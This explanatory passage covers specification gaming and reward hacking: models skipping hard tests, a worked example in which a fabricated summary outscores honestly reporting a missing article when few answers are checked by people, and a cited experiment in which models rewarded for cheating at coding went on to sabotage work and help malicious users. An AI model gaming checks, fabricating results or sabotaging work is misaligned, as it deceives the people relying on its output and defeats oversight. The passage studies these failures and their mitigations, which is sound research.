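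A model can game a specification without caring about reward. Højmark and colleagues, in their study summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explain that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone will score it. Such a trick raises the return without producing the good that the return was supposed to measure. Conversely, a model that does think about its score may behave well if good behaviour scores highly.

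The cause is usually that the grader knows too little. Suppose that reporting the missing article earns 0, and a made-up summary earns 1 if only the automatic check sees it and −1 if a person reads it. Making up the summary has the higher expected return if people read fewer than half of the answers. A policy trained on these rewards would maximise expected value as the grader measures it, but the person who wanted a summary would be worse off. This doesn't count against expected value as a standard of rightness, since a consequentialist would say that the rewards were wrong. But people can train a machine only on somebody's assessment of an outcome's value, not on the true value, and that assessment depends on the assessor's evidence.

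Such training can also affect behaviour outside the graded task. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in real coding environments where cheating earned reward. The models went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users in other tests. Either preventing the cheating or using more varied safety training avoided this. Simpler precautions have also helped. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit particular features of a task, or let them give up if they couldn't complete it, specification gaming became much rarer but didn't disappear.
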